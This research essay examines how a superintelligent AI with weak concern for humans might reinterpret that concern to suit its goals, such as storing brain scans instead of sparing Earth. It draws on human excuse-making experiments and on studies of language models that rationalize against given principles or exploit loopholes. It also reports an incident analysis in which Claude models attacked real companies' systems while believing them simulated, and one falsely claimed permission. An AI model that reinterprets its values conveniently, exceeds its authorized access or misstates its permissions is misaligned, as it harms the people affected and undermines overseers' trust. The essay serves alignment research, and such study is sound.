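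From the outside, an AI that hedges can look very much like one that deceives itself. Suppose an AI gives a concern a weight of a trillionth and is 90 percent sure that the concern refers to A, 9 percent sure that it refers to B and 1 percent sure that it refers to C. It satisfies B and C but not A. People lose the Earth and live on as simulations, although the AI thinks this is probably not what its concern was about. Its beliefs are still accurate, and it would satisfy A as well if sunlight became unimportant enough to its other goals.

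An AI that hedges would rarely store records without ever running them. Even at a weight of a trillionth, it needs only a one-in-a-thousand credence in B to run the simulations. In the discussion of his notes, Greenblatt similarly expected an AI that had made the scans to run some of them if it had any motive to, because this would take very few resources on a cosmic scale. An AI that only stored everyone would have to be almost certain that running the scans had no value, or be choosing by some other rule.

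Deciding separately whether to satisfy each reading makes sense only if the AI can satisfy several at once. It usually can, since it could scan people without harming them and let them go on living. Where it has to choose, the size of the sacrifice each reading requires matters more. Suppose an AI gives the weak value a weight of a billionth and has a credence of 0.5 in A and 0.3 in C. Satisfying A alone would gain it $0.5\times 10^{-9}$ and lose it $0.45\times 10^{-9}$, a net gain of $0.05\times 10^{-9}$. Satisfying C alone would gain it about $0.3\times 10^{-9}$ and lose it almost nothing. If it could satisfy only one, it would choose C, the records, even though it thought A more likely and would also gain on net from satisfying A.

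### When several readings fit equally well

Hedging requires each reading to have some chance of being right. If the old value never settled which reading was meant, none is right, and an AI might reasonably treat all those that fit as equally good. It would then choose the one that least hinders its stronger goals. This resembles judging afterwards, but here the evidence still limits which readings the AI can choose. If C doesn't fit the old value, the AI can't choose it, however little it hinders those goals, and if only A fits, the AI must choose A.

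An AI that hedges between readings becomes safer for people as $w$, the weight it gives to humans, grows. Raising $w$ makes no difference if the AI instead chooses, among the readings that fit, the one that leaves the most for its other goals. That AI chooses C over A at a weight of a trillionth, and it would still choose C if a tenth of its total concern were for humans, because C satisfies that concern as well as A does and leaves more for everything else. Training it to care more about people would not correct this. Making sure that C is never among the candidate readings would help more.

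An AI doesn't have to break a tie by choosing the reading that makes it give up the least. That rule assumes that satisfying *any one* reading that fits fully satisfies the concern. An AI could equally well insist on satisfying *every* reading that fits. To satisfy A, B and C together, it would give up $4.5\times 10^{-10}$ for the Earth plus amounts too small to notice, so an AI with a weight of a billionth would leave people alive, run copies of them and store records as well. The old value doesn't determine which of these policies is correct, and a designer worried about readings that let the AI give up very little would have good reason to prefer the stricter one.

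The table below gives the results for an AI with a credence of 0.6 in A, 0.25 in B and 0.15 in C. The last row is for the case where the AI also thinks all three fit its old value equally well.

| Rule | At a millionth | At a billionth | At a trillionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle first (on A) | A | A | nothing |
| Judge afterwards | C | C | C |
| Hedge | A, B and C | A, B and C | B and C |
| Break the tie by price | C | C | C |

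### One star or a hundred billion

So far the price of A has been a share of one star's output. An AI that could build a shell around the Sun could probably travel to other stars too, and there are about a hundred billion in the Milky Way, according to ESA's *How many stars are there in the Universe?*. If we treat the Sun as an average star, the price of A falls to

$$\frac{4.5\times 10^{-10}}{10^{11}} = 4.5\times 10^{-21}$$

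All three weights are now far greater than what the AI would lose by sparing the Earth. Even at a weight of one trillionth, an AI that hedged would spare the Earth unless its credence in A was below about one in 200 million. An AI that settled on A would also spare the Earth at all three weights.

But C has become cheaper by the same factor, so it is still about 45 billion times cheaper than A. An AI that judges afterwards or breaks ties by price still chooses C. Greater wealth helps people only if the AI compares the price of a reading with how much it cares.

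The calculation also assumes that the AI's concern for humans grows with its wealth. One reader of Greenblatt's notes thought it was a fallacy to infer that an agent who cares slightly about something will spend a slight share of its resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will buy only peaches, however much money they have, rather than fill a hundredth of the pantry with apples. Similarly, an AI might value humanity's survival at a trillionth of what it could do with one star. Leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up 450 times that value, and owning another hundred billion stars wouldn't change this.

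Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent is willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of whatever it turns out to have. He thought this was a natural way to care slightly about something, and noted that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader agreed that people sometimes behave like this, as a mind of bargaining parts might, but thought it a poor description of a typical AI trained by reinforcement learning. Neither had evidence about how such an AI would value human survival as it gained resources, and at a weight of a trillionth the answer could decide whether the Earth survives.

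For an AI that planned to spread beyond the Milky Way, the Earth's sunlight would be an even smaller share of the resources it could reach. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that his comparison with Arnault should have counted the rest of the reachable universe, which would reduce that share by a factor of something like $10^{20}$. But such an AI would also lose more by waiting. If each of Ord's 20 billion galaxies had as many stars as ours, a month's delay would lose the AI nearly $10^{20}$ times as much as giving up the Earth's sunlight. An AI with a weight of a billionth would still accept the month if its credence in A was above about 0.02. With a weight of a trillionth, it would refuse the month at any credence. It would also refuse B and C if scanning everyone took a month, and might keep only what it already had, such as the writing it was trained on.

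The faster an AI could grow, the shorter the delay from sparing people is likely to be, and the less it would give up by sparing them. Christiano guessed the delay would be about a month, but he thought the views of people like Soares and Yudkowsky, who expect much faster growth, implied hours or days. An AI that waited a single day would lose about half a trillionth of the reachable universe, so even one with a weight of a trillionth would wait that long if it was reasonably sure its concern meant A.

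### A budget in place of a weight

A reading that takes fewer resources helps the agent's main projects only if the resources it saves go to them. A company that may keep whatever its charity department doesn't spend has a reason to define "charity" narrowly, but a narrow definition saves the company nothing if its founder has put the money in a trust that can spend it only on charity.

Suppose the AI sets aside a fixed share $\beta$ of its resources for its concern for humans, and nothing left over returns to the main projects. It then has no reason to subtract the resources a reading uses from that reading's value. Those resources matter only because the readings it chooses must together fit within $\beta$. With a budget of a billionth of the Sun's output, the AI can carry out A and have more than half left, which is enough for B and C many times over. Choosing C alone would leave nearly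 the whole budget unused without benefiting the main projects, so even an AI that considered A and C equally good would have no reason to prefer C.

Some agents would behave as if they had a budget without anyone giving them one. The calculations above assumed that the main projects do better in exact proportion to their resources. Suppose instead that each doubling of resources is worth the same amount, both to the main projects and to the weak value. An AI that spends a share $x$ on its concern for humans then maximizes

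$$(1-w)\ln(1-x) + w\ln x$$

which is greatest when $x = w$. It spends exactly a millionth of its resources on a concern with a weight of a millionth, whatever the price of the reading. If it adopted a cheaper reading, it would get more of whatever that reading counts as good for humans, and its main projects would get the same share as before. An AI that judged its readings afterwards might still prefer the cheap one, because a trillion stored records would look to it like a greater success than eight billion living people. But it would be doing this for the sake of its concern for humans, as it then understood it.

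A budget that was too small would still rule out A. A trillionth of one star's output, for example, would cover only B and C, though the AI could choose honestly between them. The AI's main projects might also influence how large a budget it set. A budget also doesn't solve the problem in Soares's example of the fish, where the five dollars are already set aside. An AI could spend its whole budget on altered successors that happened to be useful to it and count this as spending on humans, much as a company might count advertising as charity. A budget can prevent this only if the AI also decides how to spend it based only on its concern for humans.

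### Storing people or leaving them alone

Even if an AI adopted the reading that required it to give up the least, that reading wouldn't have to be bad for people. Reading C is about as bad as a reading could be, but the AI could also decide that caring about humans means not interfering with them. It would then need no scanners, simulated world or theory of what people want, and would give up only what it could have gained from the Earth and its sunlight.

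For an AI that wants all of the Sun's light, leaving people alone means giving up at least as much as A. But an AI that moved its work to other stars, or needed only a few gigawatts and a handful of asteroids, would lose nothing by leaving the Earth as it was. Storing everyone would still require it to build the scanners and use them on eight billion people. Non-interference would therefore be a smaller sacrifice than storage, and an AI that judged afterwards or broke ties by choosing the smaller sacrifice would prefer it. The same bias could lead one AI to store us and another to leave us alone, depending on what their main projects required.

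Yudkowsky gives reasons to doubt that an AI would want so little. An AI with a hundred different goals would probably have at least one that a little more energy could always serve slightly better, and that one goal would be enough to make it want all of the Sun's light. He also expects companies to regard an AI that is content with a solar panel in the woods as a failure and replace it. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt allows that some AIs might dislike rapid growth, but he argues that if even one powerful AI wanted it, the growth would happen anyway unless the others stopped it.

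Non-interference would probably not be complete either. An AI that worried about rivals would want to stop people from building another superintelligence, which would require at least some surveillance. It might also watch a plague spread without helping. Most people would surely still choose non-interference over being stored.

The resources an AI spends on people are a poor guide to how well they would fare overall. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues that it would be horrible for an AI to value us as historical relics. Such an AI might devote all the resources needed to keep Earth sunlit and then forbid anyone on it to change anything. By the figures used here, a simulation would take hundreds of thousands of times fewer resources, and people might have far more freedom inside it. One participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes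 doubted that most people would choose a bare shelter over a simulation with a higher standard of living, although the shelter would keep them alive in the ordinary sense.

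## How people interpret ambiguous obligations that cost them something

An AI that interpreted its weak value in whichever way least hindered its stronger goals would be doing something people often accuse one another of. For example, someone who has promised to "help with the move" may decide, on a hot Saturday, that this only ever meant lending the van. Economists have tested whether people reason this way, mostly by giving students small sums of money and an ambiguous obligation. Many of these experiments are versions of the *dictator game*, in which one person, the dictator, decides how to divide money with a recipient who has no say.

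### Unknown odds

In an experiment in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior* (Haisley and Weber, 2010), dictators chose between a fairly equal split and an unfair one, which was less generous and made the recipient's payment depend on a lottery with a 50 percent chance. Sometimes the dictators knew these odds. At other times the lottery was ambiguous, meaning they didn't know the odds, though the real chances were the same.

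People usually prefer lotteries with known odds to ambiguous ones. A dictator who felt this way on the recipient's behalf should have been more reluctant to choose the unfair split when the odds were unknown. Instead, dictators chose it more often, and they overestimated how much the recipient would get on average. An earlier version of the paper, *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness* (2005), reports that they overestimated even though they could earn money by estimating accurately.

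The bias disappeared among dictators who had already made choices about risky and ambiguous lotteries that affected only themselves. In those earlier choices they showed the usual dislike of ambiguity, and they did not later view it more favorably when doing so would have helped justify a selfish choice.

If people simply thought better of ambiguous lotteries when somebody else was going to receive the money, their earlier choices shouldn't have made any difference. It seems more likely that the dictators formed a favourable opinion because it was useful, and found this harder once they had acted on the opposite opinion. An AI might be able to resist the influence of its stronger goals in a similar way. Before it had any plans for the Earth, it could record whether it thought a brain scan that nobody ever runs was a living person, and hold itself to that answer later.

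However, the experimenters imposed this precaution by choosing the order of the tasks, and nothing suggests that the dictators knew they would have been biased without it. The earlier choices were also very similar to the later one, whereas an AI might have to commit to an interpretation that covers technology it hasn't invented yet. It would have to commit before it wanted the Earth for something else, because after that it might record the convenient answer.

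### Excuses for keeping the money

People can also protect a convenient belief by not checking it. Dana, Weber and Kuang studied this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007). Moral wiggle room means circumstances that let people act selfishly without feeling selfish. Participants could take $6 and leave another person $1, or take $5 and leave the other person $5. When they knew both people's payoffs, only 27 percent took the $6.

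In a second version, the dictators knew what they would get but not what the other person would get. The $6 option might leave the other person with $1, as before, or with $5, which would make it better for both. A dictator could find out for free by clicking a button. Among those whose real options were the same as in the first version, 63 percent took the $6.

None of these dictators had to believe anything false. An AI could similarly arrive at a convenient reading by never asking people what they wanted, or by not looking closely at the examples that would have settled the question. Its reasoning would then contain no mistakes, and someone who inspected its beliefs might find only that it was uncertain.

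In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) tested whether people exaggerate a risk when it gives them a reason not to donate. For each of 100 Stanford undergraduates, she first found the donation to the American Red Cross that the student valued as much as $10 for themselves. She then introduced a risk that the donation would come to nothing. When the alternative was a smaller but certain donation, a 5 percent risk reduced the value that participants put on the risky donation by 8 percent. When the alternative was money for themselves, the same risk reduced it by 32 percent.

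The participants also became more tolerant of risk when this favoured them. When a payment to themselves had a 50 percent chance of being nothing, they valued it about 50 percent less if no donation was at stake, but only 40 percent less if the alternative was a certain donation. They knew the exact odds throughout. So an AI with precise credences in each reading of "humans" could still give too much weight to the 5 percent chance that its concern didn't require sparing the Earth.

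An experiment by Di Tella and colleagues (2015) comes closest to the test for telling drift from pull, because it varied only how much people stood to gain. In each pair, both participants began with ten tokens. One could take a bribe that made everyone's tokens less valuable. The other could take tokens from their partner, without knowing whether the partner had taken the bribe. The experimenters randomly set the most they could take at either two or eight tokens. The potential bribe-takers didn't know their partner's limit, so it couldn't have affected how many of them took the bribe.

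The number of tokens people could take affected what they believed. Those who could take eight had more to gain from thinking badly of their partner than those who could take two, and they were 32.5 percentage points more likely to think that their partner had taken the bribe.

### Repeating the experiments

In *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (2022), Ahumada, Chen and colleagues repeated these last three experiments at the University of Pittsburgh, with a children's hospital in place of the stranger in Dana's experiment and of the Red Cross in Exley's. The effects below are in percentage points:

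| Effect | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information increases selfish choices | 36 | 38 |
| Having one's own money at stake lowers the value of a risky donation | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| Having a donation at stake raises the value of a risky payment to oneself | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Having more to gain increases belief that one's partner is corrupt | 32.5 | 22.5 |
| Having more to gain increases the estimated share of corrupt people in the session | 15.1 | 3.0 |

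The result for hidden information replicated very well, with 213 usable participants compared with 35 in the original study. The effect on risky donations was about half as large as in the original study, and the effect on beliefs about one's partner narrowly missed statistical significance. The other two effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

Even the first row may overstate the effect. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined 56 comparisons from experiments of this type, with 6,531 participants. They found that 40 percent of people avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and that this reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. That reduction is less than half the size of the one Dana, Weber and Kuang first reported.

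Ahumada and colleagues suggest that the last two rows of the table differ because people distort their beliefs only as much as they need to. To justify taking tokens from your partner, you only need to think that this person is corrupt, so your opinion of everybody else can stay accurate. They also mention that the difference may come from their instructions, which made it clearer that partners didn't know the limits. Another team used the original instructions and found both effects. But if the first explanation is right, motivated reinterpretation could be hard to detect in an AI, because its concept of a human might look normal in every case except the one that affected its plans.

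A larger study casts some doubt on how much ambiguity itself matters. In *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving* (2019), Garcia, Massoni and Villeval used Exley's method with 200 people in France and analysed the choices of 178 of them. Some lotteries had a known 50 percent chance of paying out. In others, participants knew only that the chance was between 25 and 75 percent, or didn't know it at all.

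People used uncertainty as an excuse to about the same extent whether or not they knew the odds. When a donation was at stake, their valuation of a lottery that paid them rose by 28.3 points if they knew the odds and by 29.8 points if they didn't. When their own money was at stake, their valuation of a lottery that paid the charity fell by 9.2 points if they knew the odds and by 6.9 points if they didn't. Neither difference between known and unknown odds was statistically significant, and the second is in the opposite direction from what Haisley and Weber's result would suggest.

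(These figures include 71 people who wouldn't give up €10 even for a €30 donation. The method treats them as if €30 would have been just enough, which can make plain selfishness look like an excuse. Without them, the effect on donations falls to almost nothing, while the effect on payments to oneself is still 17 points or more. In Pittsburgh it was the effect on donations that survived and the effect on payments to oneself that didn't, so only Exley found both. Leaving out the most selfish people could also hide a real effect, since they were the ones most inclined to use excuses.)

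Garcia and colleagues point out that Haisley and Weber asked dictators to value the lotteries after they had chosen. The high estimates might therefore reflect how people remember a selfish choice rather than why they made it. This is a reasonable objection to the evidence about beliefs, but it doesn't explain why the dictators chose the unfair split more often.

They also suggest that people may give less under ambiguity just because they dislike ambiguity. That doesn't seem to fit Haisley and Weber's experiment, where the ambiguous lottery came with the *unfair* option, so a dislike of ambiguity should have made that option less attractive to anyone who cared about the recipient. Even so, another dictator experiment, by Cettolin and colleagues (2017), also found that people behaved much the same under ambiguity and known risk. It seems fairly safe to conclude that people use uncertainty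 as an excuse, but it is much less clear that they do so more when they don't know the odds.

There is less evidence on whether earlier choices remove the bias. Garcia and colleagues also looked for this effect. They compared the 132 decisions that people made before facing any lottery without a conflict between themselves and the charity with the decisions people made later. They found no difference, but they hadn't designed the experiment to test this, and it could easily have missed one. The finding that earlier choices remove the bias therefore depends mainly on Haisley and Weber's experiment. This is unfortunate, because it is the finding in this research that a designer of AI systems could most easily use.

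Ahumada and colleagues also found that people who used one kind of excuse did not tend to use the others. People who were plainly selfish in one experiment tended to be selfish in another, but those who avoided information were no more likely than anyone else to exaggerate a risk or think badly of a partner. The reason may be that people feel they can use only so many excuses in front of one experimenter. But if excuse-making depends this much on the situation, an agent that interpreted its obligations honestly in one test might not do so in another.

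### Sincere and insincere versions of fairness

Most of these experiments concern beliefs about facts, such as the odds of a lottery or what a partner did. The experiment in *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion* (2013), by Bicchieri and Chavez, is closer to the situation of an AI that has to decide what an ambiguous value requires. They randomly divided 64 people into proposers, who suggested how to share $10, and responders, who could accept the offer or reject it, in which case both got nothing. A proposer could offer an equal split, keep $8 and offer $2, or let a coin flip choose between those two splits. The coin gave each person an even chance of the split that gave them more, but on average it left the proposer with $6.50 and the responder with $3.50.

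Everyone agreed the equal split was fair, and most people in both groups thought keeping $8 was unfair, but they disagreed about the coin. When both sides would know that the proposer had used it, 81 percent of proposers called it fair, compared with 52 percent of responders. Proposers expected 76 percent of responders to find it fair. Since chance had decided who was a proposer, the role must have produced most of the difference between proposers and responders. Of the 14 proposers who chose the coin, 11 said it was fair, so they seem to have sincerely believed in the version of fairness that suited them.

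In another round, Bicchieri and Chavez didn't let responders who were offered $2 know whether the proposer or the coin had chosen that amount. Fifteen proposers kept the $8 outright, compared with 4 when the responders could tell. Eleven of the 15 thought this was unfair, and on average the 15 expected only about a fifth of responders to think it was fair.

So people who had been willing to reinterpret fairness usually did not do so when they could break the rule unnoticed. Their reinterpretation seems motivated, while knowingly breaking the rule resembles an AI that stores people's brains even though it knows that its concern for them requires more.

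The proposers' self-interest also changed their opinion only of the coin. They had even more to gain from believing that an $8 share was fair, but they were not significantly more likely than responders to believe it. The coin was different because many responders also thought it was fair, so there was already a reasonable case for it. An agent that gave its other goals a small weight when interpreting its values would show the same pattern. If people are a guide, an AI's main projects would have more influence over whether it counts a simulated person as human than over whether it counts poisoning someone as helping them.

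Obligations can also conflict with each other. *Moral Motive Selection in the Lying-Dictator Game* describes an experiment in which participants couldn't be both fair and truthful, and they tended to follow whichever obligation benefited them more. An AI whose concern for humans included both keeping them alive and respecting their wishes might similarly follow whichever better served its stronger goals. It could then justify everything it did by a value it really held, without having changed what any of its values meant.

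### When the object of the obligation changes

In a few experiments, people's interests affected what they took an instruction or a moral concern to apply to. PsyPost's *Ambiguous situations make it easier to justify ethical transgressions* describes one in which participants had to report the number on the die nearest to a target. Some earned more for reporting higher numbers, and others earned money for accuracy. When higher numbers paid more, people tended to look at a high number on the second-nearest die, and they reported it by mistake more often. When the experimenters placed the target almost halfway between two dice, this ambiguity also affected the reports.

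"The nearest die" always referred to a particular die, so these were errors, which anyone could have confirmed by measuring. The eye movements suggest one way such errors arise. People looked longer at the tempting die and less at the right one, so the bias affected what evidence they gathered before answering.

Research on meat-eating is closer to the case of an AI and humanity. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian and colleagues note that many people like eating meat but don't want to hurt creatures with minds. They found that people attribute fewer mental capacities to animals they consider suitable for eating. Meat-eaters also thought a cow or a sheep had less of a mind after reading that it would be slaughtered for food than after reading that it would go on grazing. Expecting to eat meat soon had a similar effect.

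The meat-eaters still cared as much about creatures with minds, but they changed their view of which creatures that concern covered. An AI that wanted our atoms could likewise keep caring about "persons" while coming to doubt that humans are very good examples of them. But the meat-eaters were judging how much of a mind cows have, which nobody knows exactly, and they did not conclude that cows have none.

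### Would an AI need an excuse?

Psychologists and economists often explain these results by people's wish to think well of themselves. In *Actions and the self* (2017), Regner and Matthey draw on a theory by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in which people are unsure how kind they are and judge this partly from their own actions. Keeping all the money is normally evidence of selfishness, but it is weaker evidence when there is another possible explanation, such as a risk that the gift would have been wasted. A person can then keep the money and still think well of themselves.

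Under the same theory, people also have a reason to be *more* generous when the outcome is uncertain. If a gift might not go through and you would then keep the money, offering a large gift is a cheap way to convince yourself that you are kind. Regner and Matthey compared the two motives in an experiment with 128 students. One person could send up to €10 to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the second person chose how much to return. In some versions, the returned money had a 10, 20 or 50 percent chance of not arriving, in which case the second person kept it. About twice as many people reduced the amount they returned in these versions as increased it. Some of those who increased it may only have wanted to make up for the risk.

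If self-image is the main cause, we can learn less about AI from the experiments. An AI may not care whether it is a good agent, as long as its projects go well. It would then not need a flattering interpretation. It could give up on reading A, in which living people stay on a sunlit Earth, while knowing that reading A was what its concern for humans had meant. The proposers who kept $8 when nobody could tell are a better model for such an AI than the ones who came to believe in the coin.

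On the other hand, language models learn from human writing, which is full of excuses, and their training rewards answers that people approve of. They might have acquired the habit without the feelings that explain it in humans. Experiments on the models are a better way to find out. If models do have something like a self-image, praising or blaming them may not help. In an article about her research, Vu argues that moralizing threatens people's self-image and makes them more likely to look away, although she thinks this needs more systematic testing.

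The obligations in these experiments also mattered far more to people than a weak value would matter to an AI. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's first version, 73 percent of dictators gave up a dollar so that someone else could have four more. An excuse is useful only to someone who would otherwise feel bound to make a sacrifice. The human evidence is therefore more relevant to an AI that gives the weak value a weight of a millionth, and might spare the Earth if it had no excuse, than to one that gives it a weight of a trillionth, and might not spare the Earth even then.

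People also stop well short of the reading that requires the least sacrifice. In the Pittsburgh replication of the hidden-information experiment, 45 percent of participants still gave up the extra dollar. When Exley's students had an excuse available, they still valued a slightly risky donation at about two-thirds of a certain one, though they could have dismissed it altogether. An AI that judged each reading by the values it would have after adopting it would have gone further toward the reading that required the least sacrifice.

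Other people may be part of what keeps us from interpreting obligations to suit ourselves. Bicchieri and Mercier (2013) surveyed third parties and found that people favour a convenient norm when outsiders would also regard it as a reasonable choice. Someone who has to explain themselves to neighbours can reinterpret a promise only so far. An AI that had taken control of the world would not have to explain itself to anyone, unless it cared what the people concerned would say about its interpretation.

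## How language models interpret principles that conflict with their training

A language model may argue for a convenient conclusion even if it has no self-image to protect. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small model to prefer one kind of option and then gave it written principles that called for the opposite. Over ten rounds of training, the model followed the principles less and increasingly argued that they supported its choice.

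Howe and Carroll started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a publicly released model from Meta, and trained a separate version for each of the four preferences. Some training questions offered a reward now or a larger one later. Others offered a safe option with a middling result or a gamble that might turn out better or worse. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, each with its reasoning, and the training favoured answers that recommended the kind of option that version was meant to prefer. The content of the reasoning didn't affect the score.

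The researchers then tested each version on about 60 new questions, with the opposing principles in its instructions. In one case the principles asked for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate reward. It misread a principle about being helpful as support for this, and it played down a principle about creating value by suggesting that the delayed option might be useless in a year. Both the version that had learned caution and the version that had learned to take risks argued this way, so a general leaning towards caution can't explain the results.

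A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (entirely genuine) to 5 (entirely motivated), and the average rating rose steadily during training. One author also rated 50 responses from the eighth round of one setting. The human and the judge gave identical scores to 27 of them, came within one point on 46, and disagreed completely on only one. This is good agreement, but it covers only one round of one setting, and the judge made mistakes, such as giving the argument about long-term benefit a 1.

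In AI 2027's story, training selects the convenient meaning of honesty. Howe and Carroll's model, by contrast, never saw the principles during training, so it was never rewarded for misreading them. It had only learned which options to recommend, and it gave strained interpretations when the principles conflicted with those options.

However, the principles unambiguously asked for the other option, so the model resembles the trustee who misreads the will even though the landowner's letter settles what it means. The principles also came from a prompt and not from the model's own values. The model may not have cared about them at all, in which case there was no weak value for its other preferences to distort.

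The main prompt may also have encouraged the arguments, because it asked the model what it thought the right answer was before asking it to go through the principles. Howe and Carroll reply that the model wrote everything in one response, so the prompt had already told it to address the principles when it gave its answer. They also tried a stricter prompt that told the model to follow the principles. Compliance was higher on average with this prompt, but in most settings it still fell as training went on, though less smoothly. They ran each experiment once and report no error bars.

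### Answers that came before the reasoning

A model might reach its answer through its written argument, or the argument might only defend an answer that something else has largely determined. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for evidence of such rationalization in the internal activity of three small models.

The researchers asked the models multiple-choice questions from four sets, covering general knowledge, science, common sense and algebra. They asked each question once on its own and again with hints that pointed to one option. A hint could be an expert's opinion, a label in the text that marked an option as correct, or an answer planted as if the model had already given it. They called a response motivated if the model chose the hinted option only when the hint was there. They also removed responses that openly mentioned the expert or the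 label, so the remaining arguments appeared to rest on the merits of the question.

Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained *probes*, separate programs that predict something about a model from its internal activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could partly predict whether its response would be motivated. Given one motivated response and one other, a probe would rank the motivated one higher between 65 and 82 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of question or hint, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These early predictions were about as good as those of another language model, GPT-5 nano, that read the complete reasoning.

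Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether a probe could identify which option the hint had favoured. For one model, with expert hints on general-knowledge questions, the probe's accuracy was 99 percent at the start of the reasoning, about 25 percent in the middle (the same as guessing among four options), and 95 percent near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer. But probes could often identify the hinted option even when the model rejected it, so a trace of the hint doesn't prove that the hint decided the answer.

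Hints changed many more answers to common-sense questions than to algebra problems. A hint has less influence when the model can calculate the answer. This fits the expectation that an AI's stronger goals would matter most when several readings of its weak value fit about equally well. Of the three kinds of hint, planted answers had the greatest effect, which suggests that a model is especially likely to defend something it appears to have said already.

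In these experiments, models changed their answers because of a hint, such as an expert's opinion, but left it out of their written reasoning. This gives us a reason not to rely on a model's own account of how it interpreted a principle. We can learn little from them about whether a model's goals would distort its principles, because an expert's opinion is evidence rather than a goal, and it may be quite reasonable to change an answer because of it.

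### Real systems that looked simulated

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines a conflict that nobody planned, unlike those that researchers set up in the previous two studies. In four cases, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks to the models' belief that the targets were simulated. By September, it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief.

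The bias was clearest in the model Claude Mythos 5. At one point it wrote that its plan would not be acceptable against a real system, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Whether its own limit on causing harm applied therefore depended on whether the system was real, and deciding that it was simulated allowed the model to continue with the task.

Anthropic showed the evidence from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time, and they judged 79 percent of it as a sign of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence that way in about 1 percent of its steps, described it as part of the simulation in 72 percent, and not addressed the question in the rest. An internal research model had spent much longer considering whether the internet it could reach was real. Its copies judged 66 percent of the evidence as a sign of reality,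 compared with 31 percent in its original reasoning.

Some of this gap might be reasonable. An agent whose instructions describe a simulation should be slower to conclude that it is in the real world than a copy that sees one piece of evidence without that background. But the background doesn't explain why Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more often when the researchers said the operators wouldn't read its answers (27 percent of answers) than when they didn't (13 percent). It also admitted possible harm much less often as it went further with its plan.

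When Anthropic replayed one of Mythos 5's decisions with stronger signs that the system was real, the model said that the target might be real in 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real reliably stopped it. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of runs.

This partly resembles an agent that gives a small weight to convenience when it interprets its values, since clear evidence overcame the bias and weaker evidence didn't. But a model that continues while admitting that the target might be real doesn't seem to depend much on the convenient belief. Anthropic calls this recklessness, and it is hard to separate here from biased interpretation.

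Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, was closer to misinterpreting an instruction. It recognized that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because its name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. Its instructions hadn't specified which systems it was allowed to touch. When researchers asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75 percent of the time. When they then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company, the model admitted every time that it had none. In replays, a notice forbidding access reduced how often it engaged with the company's system from about 69 percent to 23 percent, and a direct instruction reduced this to zero.

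Part of the bias may be drift, a habit the models learned in training rather than an effect of the task. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one has usually been right.

One of the replays suggests that pressure to finish the task mattered. The research model had lost access to its original target, and Anthropic gave it a way to abandon the task without a penalty. When the replay started from the moment the target disappeared, the model quit every time within four steps. When it started from the point where the model was considering whether the internet was real, the model quit 40 percent of the time within ten steps. But Anthropic measured whether the model quit, not whether having that option made it read the evidence more fairly.

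More recent models show less biased reasoning. Anthropic scored this bias in simulated tests from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Mythos 5 had a median score of 4, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 each had a median of 1. A version of Mythos 5 with more alignment training, which can include rewarding a model for stopping when a task is impossible, had a median of 2. Some models also admitted the bias when someone pointed it out. The research model conceded at least part of it in every answer, and in 28 percent of answers it reversed its conclusion and said the internet was real. Mythos 5 was much less likely to concede any bias.

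### Swapping the payoffs

An experiment can tell drift from pull by changing only how much each reading detracts from an agent's main goals. No study from 2026 appears to have done this with a language model's reading of a principle. The closest experiment is in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025), which gave models an ambiguous rule in a card game and swapped the payoffs of its two readings.

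In one example, a player earns 10 points if the card "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. The model holds a black, heart-shaped card with an H on it. It gets 10 points if the H alone satisfies the rule, and 90 if the card must also be diamond-shaped. Each rule also has a version with the two payoffs swapped, so a model that always reads the rule the same way gets the better payoff half the time and scores 50, while one that always chooses the more profitable reading scores 100.

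Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.8, Gemini 2.0 Flash 59.7 and GPT-4o 55.3. Several other models scored close to 50. These models are old now, and none came near 100, but the first three chose their interpretation partly based on what they would gain from it.

The models weren't necessarily deceiving themselves. In the black card example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out both readings and then argued for the one worth 90 points because it was instructed to get as many points as it could. A lawyer might do the same for a client without believing the argument. Both the goal and the rule came from the prompt, so the model wasn't reinterpreting anything it valued.

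Choi and colleagues also told models to keep as many of their objects as possible but to give some away on request. When a user asked for "some" gold rings, for instance, a model could comply by giving only one. Llama 3.1 70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials. Raising the price of the objects made no significant difference to any model. But the models' goal was to keep a large *number* of objects, and giving away an expensive one reduced that number no more than giving away a cheap one. The result therefore doesn't show that the size of a sacrifice is irrelevant.

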